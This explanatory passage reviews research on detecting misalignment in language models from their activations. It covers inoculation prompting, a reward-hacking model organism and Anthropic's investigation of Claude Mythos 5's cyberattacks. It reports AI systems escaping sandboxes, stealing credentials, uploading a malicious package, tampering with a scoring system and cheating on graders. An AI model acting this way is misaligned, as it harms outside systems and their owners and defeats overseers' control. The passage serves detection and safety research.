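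Activations can help find the cues. In *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting*, Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on five kinds of bad advice, each time with the "malicious, evil assistant" inoculation prompt. The smaller models gave misaligned answers 1.2% of the time with no system prompt and 48.1% of the time with the inoculation prompt restored. Other system prompts produced rates in between.

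The team wanted to predict which system prompts would bring the behaviour back. They averaged the activations at the end of the prompt over all the inoculated training examples, giving a vector μ. They then tried each system prompt t with a set of questions Q and measured how closely the resulting activations h matched it:

similarity(t) = (1/|Q|) Σ_q cos(h(q, t), μ).

The ranking by activation similarity correlated with the ranking by misaligned answers at 0.89 in the smaller models and 0.77 in the larger ones. Comparing the meaning of the prompts' text gave only 0.67 and 0.51. In a second test, where the hidden habit was writing in capital letters, activation similarity gave correlations of 0.90 and 0.92, while the text comparison did slightly worse than chance. Similarity and behaviour were measured on different questions.

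An outside screener can't use this method directly, because computing μ requires the inoculated training examples. A developer, who has those examples, could average the model's activations over the training transcripts in which the model cheated, rank a large collection of everyday prompts by their similarity to that average, and test the model's behaviour on the closest ones. Kwon and colleagues haven't tried this, and their results are correlations from one model family. Still, this would use ordinary prompts better than averaging over all of them, since a conditional disposition is likely to affect only a few.

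### Misalignment that nobody planted

Researchers can check a readout from a model organism against a description of the misalignment they implanted, but when misalignment arises by accident, no one has such a description.

Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, studied a case between implanted and natural misalignment. To imitate a training run by a less careful developer, they trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 real training environments that they knew it could cheat in. They left the opportunities to cheat in place but did not design the behaviour that resulted. In simulated cybersecurity tests, the model broke out of its sandbox, stole credentials and attacked other organisations' systems to get an answer key. The version from before this training never made an unauthorised attack.

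When there was no clear grader to satisfy, the model appeared aligned, and the team found no evidence of self-preservation or research sabotage. One author writes that it is very hard to tell from ordinary behavioural tests that the model is misaligned, and calls for new techniques, such as interpretability-based ones. A request for a recipe has no grader, so it is an ordinary prompt for this model. The version of the model from before the cheating could serve as the reference.

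Misalignment has also appeared in models that developers meant to be safe. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which Claude models attacked real systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, a public library of Python software. Fifteen outside machines installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

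Anthropic attributes the incidents to recklessness and biased reasoning. Mythos 5 kept writing that it was in a simulation. When separate copies of the model saw the same evidence piece by piece, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems, but during the incident the model clearly made that judgment for only about 1% of its actions. Anthropic's testing before release had not indicated misalignment this severe, and its investigators could not find a single root cause in the training.

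Investigators then read Mythos 5's activations from the incident, using natural language autoencoders and a lens that compares activations with those that usually precede a given word. The readings weakly suggested that the model's statements were sometimes inconsistent with its internal state or expressed too much confidence given that state. The investigators put more trust in the model's written reasoning and its answers to follow-up questions. They had two advantages that a screen lacks, because the model was misbehaving at the time and they knew where to look.

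A model that convinces itself that its targets are fake also partly resembles Haralambiev's fanatic. Anthropic found no evidence that Mythos 5 was explicitly aware of misleading anyone, so a probe for deceptive intent might have detected little even during the attack.

*Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of results on reward hacking, reports further evidence from ordinary model development. Researchers used a model's internals to compare it before and after post-training, and found that "task cheating" rose more than any other category of misbehaviour. This is broadly consistent with the model's behaviour in the same evaluations, which caught it tampering with a scoring system. However, the researchers had picked the categories beforehand, so the comparison was not a blind test of whether a readout could discover the problem.

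### Why organisms could mislead in either direction

Comparing a model with its predecessor probably works better on model organisms than it would on natural misalignment. Narrow training data leaves a theme in the activations, but accidental misalignment usually arises during much broader training. The drop from 41.1% to 10.8% for integrated organisms suggests how much this difference could matter, though preference training is only one stage of training. Szablewski and colleagues expect quirks that enter at earlier stages to be even harder to detect.

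A clean reference is also harder to find for natural misalignment. A model organism's original model lacks the implanted quirk by design, but Anthropic had already seen milder recklessness and biased reasoning in models before Mythos 5, so subtracting a predecessor's activations could cancel part of the signal. Comparing Mythos 5 with a successor would have a similar problem, because a newer model can be an improvement without being safe. In a simulated version of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time.

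Natural dispositions may also be harder to name. A judge can recognise "submarine" in a list, but no single word describes a tendency to read evidence in whatever way allows the task to continue. The tokens that reflect this tendency could look innocent.

Natural misalignment may also be easier to detect than implanted quirks. Szablewski and colleagues wanted quirks that almost never appeared without their trigger, which makes the organisms harder to detect on ordinary prompts. Developers have no such aim in a real training run. A model that has learned to pursue reward across 80 environments may represent graders and scores in many situations, and may do so more strongly than a small model represents a taste for Italian food. Some organisms, including half of those in AuditBench, also had extra training that penalised confessions, which accidental misalignment would not normally involve.

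Qi and colleagues' model could help determine which effect is larger. In a blind test, screeners would receive the model, its starting checkpoint and several versions trained for equally long in environments where cheating was impossible, all unlabeled. They would read activations only on prompts with no grader. If they could pick out the cheating model, the result would be better evidence about natural misalignment than another success on cake recipes, though it would still cover only one model, trained by people who were looking for misbehavior.
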